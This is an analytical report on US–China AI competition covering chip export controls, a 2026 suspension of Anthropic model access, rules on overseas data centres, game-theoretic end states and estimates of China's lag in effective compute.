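# How US–China AI competition could end: separate technology systems, arms control or failed containment

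## Chips, models and export controls

The United States and China produce almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the chips these systems need and the machines that make those chips. For part of June 2026 it also controlled access to two American AI models. These controls amount to containment, an effort to keep China's AI capability well behind that of the United States. US policymakers have not agreed on how the policy should end. The two countries' AI industries could separate permanently, the controls could delay China's progress until the two governments agree on limits, or China could catch up despite the controls. Which outcome is most likely depends on what it takes to build an AI system, who makes the parts, and what the American rules, which have changed direction several times,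 forbid.

### How a frontier model is trained and run

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models available at the time. Familiar American examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Moonshot and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese developers. Each model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

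Training sets the model's numerical parameters. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on worked examples, human judgements and tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems. On the checkable tasks, the model makes many attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to the good ones.

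By a common rule of thumb, the main training run takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 10^26 operations. (Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count.) Nvidia's H200 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usually used in training, and in a large installation perhaps 40% of that goes to useful work. At that rate, one H200 would take about 8,000 years to train the model, and 30,000 of them would take a little over three months, provided that they can exchange intermediate results fast enough to work as one machine.

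Compute is the computing power needed to train and run models, and the number and quality of a developer's chips determine how much compute it has. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They also report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

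Running a trained model, called inference, also requires chips. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the relevant parameters from memory. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least eight chips, and a service with millions of users runs many copies. A chip shortage therefore limits how widely a country can use its models as well as how large a model it can train.

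Developers also choose who gets a model's weights, the parameters set by training. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can run and change the models, and they cannot withdraw the weights afterwards. Others can still copy some of a closed model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

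### Who makes the scarce parts

An AI industry depends on a technology stack, whose layers run from chipmaking tools up through chips, software and models to cloud services and standards. A handful of firms, nearly all in the United States or allied countries, make products in the lower layers that almost no one else can make.

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, with AMD and Broadcom as smaller American rivals. Chip designers use specialised software. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the export controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as the market leaders in that software. Nvidia doesn't make its own chips but sends the designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures most of the world's advanced processors. The nearest Chinese equivalents are Huawei for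 design and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) for manufacturing.

TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The Dutch government has not licensed their export to China. Older deep ultraviolet machines, which use 193-nanometre light, can still draw fine patterns if the factory splits each one into several coarser exposures, a slower technique called multi-patterning. TSMC used it for its early 7-nanometre chips, and SMIC used it for the 7-nanometre processor that appeared in a Huawei phone in September 2023.

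The remaining scarce part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips with thousands of vertical connections, placed right beside the processor. A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it slowly. Conventional memory transfers 25 gigabytes a second and modern HBM 3,350, according to CSIS. By its figures, three companies supplied the whole HBM market in 2023: SK Hynix of South Korea with 53%, Samsung with 38% and the American firm Micron with 9%.

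So much chip production happens outside the United States that a ban on American exports alone would cover little of it. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods made abroad if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence.

### US policy from October 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, issued the original controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, the software and machines for making them, and components for those machines. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said the previous month that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI.

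The rules grade a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 2022 rule restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's processing power but cut the exchange speed to 400 gigabytes a second, so it could be sold to China without a licence.

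A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the rules, effective 17 November 2023. It removed the threshold for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so the rules covered the A800, and it added chips with scores as low as 1,600 if they packed that performance into a small area. It also required licences for exports to 43 more countries, to stop chips from reaching China through third parties. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip designers that if they designed a new chip to get around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

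In December 2024 the bureau barred sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the HBM2E generation onwards, including the memory that Huawei's main AI processors were using at the time. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and usually cannot get one.

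The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, one of the Biden administration's last acts, went much further. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by tier of country. It would also have put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, initially those trained on 10^26 operations or more, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general date for compliance. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

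The administration then loosened its policy on sales to China itself. In April 2025 it had demanded a licence even for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to fit under the 2023 limits; in July it said it would grant such licences. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau, which had previously presumed it would refuse applications to export such chips to China, now reviews each one on its merits if the chip was already on sale in the United States and the exporter meets a set of conditions. The rule did not itself approve any sale. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the new treatment covers chips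 with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold. Nvidia's next-generation B200, at about 36,000, is above the new limit.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Before June 2026, Washington had enforced export controls on hardware but not on models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the company's two most advanced models. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly distinguish foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

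Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration, which showed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. That assessment comes from an interested party. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that Commerce sent the letter. Fortune (2026) also attributed the order to fears that users could get round the models' guardrails.

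The controls lasted less than three weeks. In late June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", and on 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. The order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including allies, though the administration cited possible misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia. In the same weeks OpenAI, at the government's request, limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

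### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent time on one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is aimed at this practice. It is an interim final rule, meaning one that binds at once while the agency collects comments. (It speaks of "Super Intelligence" throughout, because an executive order has substituted that term for "artificial intelligence".)

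Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across linked sites. That is about 760 H200s, which would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to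 show their users.

Separately, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be sent on to forbidden destinations. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, and the commerce secretary can add countries. The rule also requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip ordered by a designer without approved status is a restricted AI chip, and it gives designers from certain countries fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

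The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the Federal Register published it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story of 16 November, had reported that it took effect immediately. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that companies with pending chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences. The official text instead gives the 90 days to data centres that were already providing significant compute to the listed companies. Those data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue.

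The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on model weights. If the government wants to restrict another model, its obvious remaining tool is a letter to the developer like the one sent in June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting the rule. Days earlier, the treasury secretary had criticised Commerce for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Congress may still legislate. The House has passed a bill to bring remote access under the export control statute, and senators have proposed mandatory chip tracking.

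### China's counter-measures

Beijing has answered mainly with controls on materials. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and, in small amounts, in chipmaking equipment. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two other metals used in electronics. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced its controls on memory and tools, and that month it also opened an investigation into an acquisition Nvidia had completed four years earlier. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven rare earths in response to American tariffs. In October it announced wider controls that would have covered foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made chips. It then suspended them for a year as part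 of a trade truce. Chinese regulators have also discouraged companies from buying the American chips that Washington does allow. In July 2025, soon after the United States agreed to license the H20, they summoned Nvidia over alleged security weaknesses in the chip, which Nvidia denied. That autumn they reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

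## What an end state is, and how the three differ

An end state is an arrangement that lasts because neither country can gain by abandoning it unilaterally. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and it need not be a good one. Suppose each country can race to build more powerful AI or hold back. Each puts a value of 4 on racing while the other holds back, 3 on both holding back, 1 on both racing, and 0 on holding back alone. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both held back.

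The outcome changes if a shared danger, such as a serious accident, lowers each country's payoff by 2 whenever either one races. Racing alone then brings 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint, so restraint can last. Joint racing can also last, because a country that stopped alone would drop from −1 to −2. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzes a series of games about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Root also concludes that shared risks, including misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, could create conditions for cooperation.

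Containment is a policy that one government chose and can drop. A forecast is a claim about what will happen by some date, and it can prove correct even if the arrangement it predicted collapses a year later. The trade truce of late 2025 was a temporary phase, set to expire after one year.

It can be hard to tell a passing phase from an end state while it is happening. In Blanchette and McElwee's *Defining Success* (2024), a collection of essays on US policy towards China, the historian Hal Brands asks how US officials could know whether a less confrontational Beijing had changed its aims or was only lowering tensions for a while. He thinks Soviet leaders often meant a temporary easing of tensions when they spoke of "peaceful coexistence" in the 1950s.

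Many writers on China policy use "end state" for the result Washington should aim at. A Reagan Foundation essay, for instance, calls for a condition that is "achievable at reasonable cost and risk". Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, who both held senior posts under President Biden, rejected a "definitive end state" and proposed "a steady state of clear-eyed coexistence", in a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Why Trying to 'Defeat' the Chinese Communist Party Could Backfire*. In this report, an end state depends on both governments' incentives, not just one government's goal. Campbell and Sullivan's steady state would qualify if it lasted because neither side could do better by abandoning it.

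### Three measures

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that without agreed measures of success, analysts alternate between praising and condemning the export controls. Three measures are enough to distinguish the possible outcomes.

Dependence is how much of one country's technology stack would stop working, or stop improving, if the other cut it off. Each country depends on the other. Chinese developers use American chips and distil American models, while American manufacturers need Chinese rare earths.

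The lag is the time one country takes to reach a level of AI capability after the other has reached it. The same lag matters more when progress is faster. If AI starts to improve twice as quickly, a country six months behind is twice as much progress behind.

Binding limits are rules on building, holding or using AI that both countries accept and that neither can drop without consequences. US export controls do not qualify, because they restrict what companies may sell and leave China free to build what it can. A joint declaration that either government could ignore without consequences would not qualify either.

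| Outcome | Dependence | Lag | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent split | Low in both directions | Any | Possible |
| Arms control | Any | Any | Yes |
| Failed containment | Any | Close to zero, or China ahead | Possible |
| Lasting American lead, no agreement | China still depends on the United States | Long | None |

Each of the first three outcomes determines only one of the three measures, so the outcomes can overlap. A split can coexist with arms control, since two countries can limit what they build without sharing a supply chain. Failed containment can also produce a split. The controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, and if those chips become good enough for China to catch up, it will no longer need American ones.

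Each outcome would last under different conditions. A split lasts if Chinese companies would not go back to chips that Washington can cut off, and if Washington sees no advantage in winning them back. Arms control lasts if each government expects the other to detect a violation and respond in a way that wipes out the gain. Whether failed containment lasts depends largely on how China catches up. If China relies on smuggled chips, rented computing power and distilled models, Washington can still gain by closing those routes, and parity may be temporary. Parity is more likely to last if China catches up with its own chips and tools, because Washington would have little left to withhold.

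### Three hard cases

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union met the conditions for all three outcomes at once, at least in nuclear weapons. Their arms industries were separate, their nuclear forces were roughly equal, and in May they signed agreements limiting missile defences and long-range missiles. Containment continued and, as Brands points out, it never ruled out cooperation on arms control. The agreements were part of détente, an easing of tension that did not end the confrontation, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Preface and Introduction* to a volume on US–China relations notes.

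The 1972 case also shows two limits of the definitions. First, a lag means little unless the capability is specified, since the Soviet Union matched the United States in missiles but was well behind in computers. Second, an end state may not last. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and withdrawal had become much less risky.

China's purchases of Nvidia's H200 are harder to classify, because China has been buying American chips while building a domestic industry to replace them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described how Beijing let the chips in a few at a time. Washington had licensed up to about 100,000 for each buyer, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to *Nvidia stops shipping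 US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Those chips could complete twenty training runs of 10^26 operations each in a little over three months.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not say why. A fall in sales like this is weak evidence that China depends less on American chips. Reuters attributes China's limits on chip imports to Beijing's wish to rely less on American technology, but Chinese companies need more and more computing power. If Chinese chips improve enough, the limits will become unnecessary, and China will be on its way to a split between the two countries' technology systems. If they do not, Beijing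 will face pressure to let the American chips in. The present arrangement therefore looks temporary, and Washington could also end it by withdrawing the licences.

The last case, which none of the three outcomes covers, is a lasting American lead with no agreement. China still depends on American technology, stays far behind and accepts no limits. This would be the result if containment kept working, and it is the case closest to the aim Sullivan stated in 2022.

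It is doubtful that such a lead could last. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), first published in Foreign Affairs, Sullivan and Tal Feldman imagine that the United States is close to superintelligence (AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself), that breakthroughs are hard to copy, and that China is not trying to get there first. The United States would then lead alone, but they write that once it succeeded, China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight". A lead is an end state only if the country behind can't close the gap by spending more, which depends on how hard AI is to copy, and can't gain from using force to stop the leader.

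### Two rival maps of the future

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible versions of that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, because US officials acted against chip smuggling, the rental of chips abroad, gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools, and distillation. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, because US officials left those routes open or loosened the controls. China also puts AI to use faster at home, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, slightly weaker systems to much of the world.

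Anthropic makes three large assumptions. It treats compute as the decisive input because developers also need compute to discover better training methods. It expects the lead to grow because better models will help build their successors and speed up research on chips and materials. And it assumes that China's chip industry will stay far behind, citing an analysis that puts Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's. On these assumptions, American policy determines which outcome occurs.

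Neither scenario is an end state as it stands. In the second, near parity depends on American chips and models, which Washington could still try to cut off. The first might become a split if carried through, since closing every route would leave China with a weaker technology stack, but one entirely its own.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells access to closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and it asks for tighter chip controls, a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal, and government support for exports of American AI. All of these would help it against Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the technology industry uses the contest with China to promote a wide agenda, from export controls to lighter regulation, though it accepts that some advocates are sincere. Anthropic's interest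 may help explain why neither of its scenarios has China catching up with chips of its own or the two governments agreeing on limits. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and the decision to allow H200 sales followed months of lobbying by its then chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, predicts a different outcome in *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026), also published in Foreign Affairs. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", meaning two leading powers with different strengths. American companies would stay ahead in the most capable models and in computing power, of which he says they control about 70% worldwide, against around 10% for Chinese companies. China would gain ground in spreading cheaper technology abroad and in building AI into machines, factories and infrastructure.

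Kahl's central assumption is that a lead in one layer does not automatically carry over to the others. He observes that the best American models are already only marginally better than the best Chinese ones at drafting text, translation and routine code. In an earlier article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five separate races, including those to innovate and to bring AI into the economy and national security. Kyle Chan (2026) lent this view some support in April, when he testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming at AGI.

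Kahl has no AI product to sell, but he served in the administration that wrote the original chip controls and is criticising its successor for loosening them. His argument that H200 sales would make a divided outcome more likely has weakened since he wrote, because Beijing has let few of the chips in. That leaves more of the Chinese market to domestic suppliers and suggests a fuller separation than he described.

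The two maps overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, and it accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. Anthropic and Kahl mainly disagree about how much of an advantage the best model gives. If such models can speed up the design of chips, robots and weapons, a lead in models will spread to every other layer, as Anthropic expects. If factories, energy and slow adoption determine the pace, Kahl's division is more likely to hold. Sullivan and Feldman start their own scheme with the same question. They think even a narrow lead could be decisive if AI is heading for superintelligence, while a long plateau would favour whichever country spreads its systems most widely.

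### Four security questions

A stable end state can still be dangerous. Four questions help assess the danger: how likely war is, how much pressure developers feel to skip safety work, how far dangerous capabilities spread to others, and whether the two countries could handle an accident together. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree with one another about several of these questions in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

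The risk of war depends largely on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, one of the contributors, argues that a government might attack because it feared that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, even if the fear was unfounded. Another, James Fearon, thinks it would be unfounded, since he doubts that AI will let any country destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces or block its retaliation. Writers outside the collection disagree more sharply about a long American lead. Anthropic calls an overwhelming advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that it could instead provoke an attack, because Chinese planners who expected the United States to reach superintelligence might strike its data centres and chip factories to avoid permanent subordination.

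Miles Brundage, who also contributed, warns that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Anthropic makes a similar argument about a neck-and-neck race with China. But Brundage says this corner-cutting is already visible in the commercial sector, where American companies also compete with one another, so China falling further behind would remove only part of the pressure.

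Fearon expects the main threat to come from individuals and small groups that use AI to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. In that case, which country leads may matter less than who publishes which models. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and Anthropic says Chinese developers often release models with dangerous uses in this form. It adds that they seem to be starting to keep their best models closed. Sullivan and Feldman think that if powerful AI proves easy to copy, the shared fear of its spread could make a US–Chinese agreement on restraint more viable, though still hard to enforce.

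An AI accident in one country could cause damage in the other, or be mistaken there for an attack. To deal with it jointly, the two governments would need a way to reach each other quickly, engineers who understood the other side's systems, and enough trust to admit a fault. A split would make such engineers harder to find. An agreement with inspections could provide some of each, but the accident might happen before any agreement is reached. In "The Corked Bottle", one of RAND's eight futures for AGI (2025), the world halts development only after a large-scale AI malfunction.

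## The argument that controls buy time

Supporters of containment argue that export controls keep China months or years behind, and that the United States will do something useful in that time. Few of them expect the controls to hold China back for ever. Their argument has four premises.

1. An AI model's capability depends on the compute that goes into it.
2. The controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers can get.
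3. The resulting lag lasts long enough to matter.
4. The United States can put the time to a stated use.

The argument fails if any one of them does. Anthropic makes the fullest case for it in *2028*. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a post in his newsletter ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding accuses the company of treating its beliefs about the contest as dogma and ignoring contrary evidence.

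### Can efficiency replace chips?

Anthropic says that most past gains in AI performance came from using more compute. One objection is that better methods can make up for missing chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that if they can, hardware restrictions may be far less effective than their supporters expect.

The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, at a reported training cost of $5–6 million. DeepSeek used the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips, according to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics. But the reported cost left out research and much else. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that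 forecasts AI progress, cites a later estimate of about $1.6 billion and credits DeepSeek's success to chips it bought before the controls took hold. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

Efficiency gains may also depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. In a training run of 10^15 operations, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result. In a run thirty times larger, it needed 26 times less. The paper attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to changes like this one, which save more as training runs grow, so a developer with few chips would benefit less from them.

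That evidence depends on extrapolating to 10^23 operations from experiments that stopped at 10^18. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the progress may come from better training data, including data that other models generate. In one early case of distillation, developers kept 97% of a model's ability using 3% of the original compute. So capability probably depends more on compute for a country trying to extend the frontier than for one copying it.

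### National totals and single projects

Chinese companies already get around the controls with smuggled and rented chips, and licensed sales could give them many more. The January 2026 rule lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers buy. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* calculates that this could allow two million sales. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that such sales can also leave the United States with fewer chips, because the H200 and the stronger B200 use the same scarce memory. If memory makers could not raise their output, every 100,000 H200s for China would delay about 75,000 B200s, and the United States would lose 1.7 units of processing power for each unit sold to China. However, Beijing kept most of the H200s out.

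Even if China has far too few chips overall, one well-supplied Chinese developer might still keep up with American rivals. CSIS judges that China can already gather enough chips to match American training runs using about 100,000 chips, and could probably keep up as runs grow to several hundred thousand. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has five times China's compute but expects it to lead by only three to six months. American chips are divided among competing companies, so the largest American project might have 15–20% of the world's compute, while a single Chinese national project could have 10%.

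CSIS answers that pooling chips will stop working as requirements grow, since one frontier model may need millions of them by 2030. The controls also affect more than training. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that they can slow a whole AI industry more easily than they can stop one training run.

### How long is the lag?

The length of the lag depends on how much more compute the leader has and how fast both sides are growing. Researchers usually measure growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A new method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles effective compute.

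Suppose the United States has R times as much effective compute as China, and both countries' totals grow by a factor of g each year. After t years China has g^t times what it has now, so it reaches today's American level when g^t = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

For R, Anthropic cites an estimate of 11, which assumes that Washington tightens the controls. AI Frontiers puts the current ratio between 9 and 12. For g, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better software to get 11.25, which it rounds down to 10 to be conservative. The lag is then ln(11) / ln(10), or about 1.04 years. If leakage cut the ratio to 4, an illustrative assumption, the lag would fall to 0.60 years.

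Other estimates of growth are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year. Epoch AI's essay on software gives a best guess of tenfold a year for efficiency gains, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Multiplying the two gives combined growth of about 50-fold a year, or 10-fold to 250-fold across that 80% range.

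| Yearly growth of effective compute | Lag at 11 to 1 | Lag at 4 to 1 | Lag at 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 12.5 months | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 12-fold (4 × 3) | 11.6 months | 6.7 months | 3.3 months |
| 50-fold | 7.4 months | 4.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 250-fold | 5.2 months | 3.0 months | 1.5 months |

A ratio of 2 to 1 is plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports IFP's projections for 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington also allowed sales of a leading Nvidia chip.

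Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, doubling the lag means squaring the ratio. This makes Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead hard to reach. At tenfold growth, an 11-to-1 ratio gives a lead of only about 12 months, and 24 months would require 100 to 1. At 50-fold growth, even 12 months would require 50 to 1. Chip controls alone are unlikely to deliver such a lead, and Anthropic's target also depends on AI-assisted research and on stopping distillation.

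The formula uses national totals, though the largest single project in each country may matter more. AI Futures Project puts those projects' shares of compute at 15–20% for the US and 10% for China, which would give a lag of only two to four months if compute grows tenfold a year. The formula also assumes that both countries' effective compute grows at the same rate, so it understates a widening lead. Finally, it covers only the time needed to train a model of a given quality, and China could catch up in training but still run far fewer copies of its models.

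The largest omission from this argument is copying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. If Chinese developers could use those savings in full, they would close an 11-to-1 compute gap in seven to ten months without adding any chips.

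### METR's finding on the pace of progress

Growth may be speeding up. Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

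Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

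Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's case for controls is stronger if progress is fast, but its public statements had underestimated the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in August that the speed-up had not reached a factor of 2, while figures in the private version of the same report implied a factor of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

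If index scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of progress means that effective compute grows a hundredfold each year instead of tenfold. At a ratio of 11 to 1, China's lag shrinks from 12.5 months to 6.2, but the capability gap stays the same because each month brings twice as much progress.

That calculation assumes the speed-up reaches both countries. If American growth rose to hundredfold a year while China's stayed at tenfold, the ratio would go from 11 to 110 within a year, and China would then need about two years to reach the level America had at that point. Anthropic says Chinese developers already use American models in their own research, which would spread some of the benefit. But they cannot use American companies' unreleased models, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration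 is clear only when the data include unreleased models.

A country with fewer chips would also gain less from the same AI researchers, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if the overall pace of progress has doubled. Training compute is not growing any faster, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, AI would have to speed up the labour by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. AI Futures Project modelled a more extreme case, in which AI multiplied the pool of top researchers a thousandfold. Progress sped up only 25 times because experiments became the bottleneck.

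### If transformative AI is near, or a decade away

The value of a delay depends on when AI becomes transformative, meaning powerful enough to remake economies and the military balance. In 2025, ICLE set out two cases without choosing between them. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, a chip shortage limits what China can do with it when it matters most. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have built its own chip supply. The controls would then have cost American companies revenue and pushed China to end its dependence on those companies, a dependence that gives the United States leverage.

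The loss of revenue does not hurt all companies equally. ICLE quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that American makers of chipmaking equipment replaced lost Chinese sales within a few quarters. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, proposes a compromise that would keep the controls on chipmaking tools, to slow China's own chip production, and drop those on finished chips. That would suit a long wait, but it would give up most of China's near-term lag.

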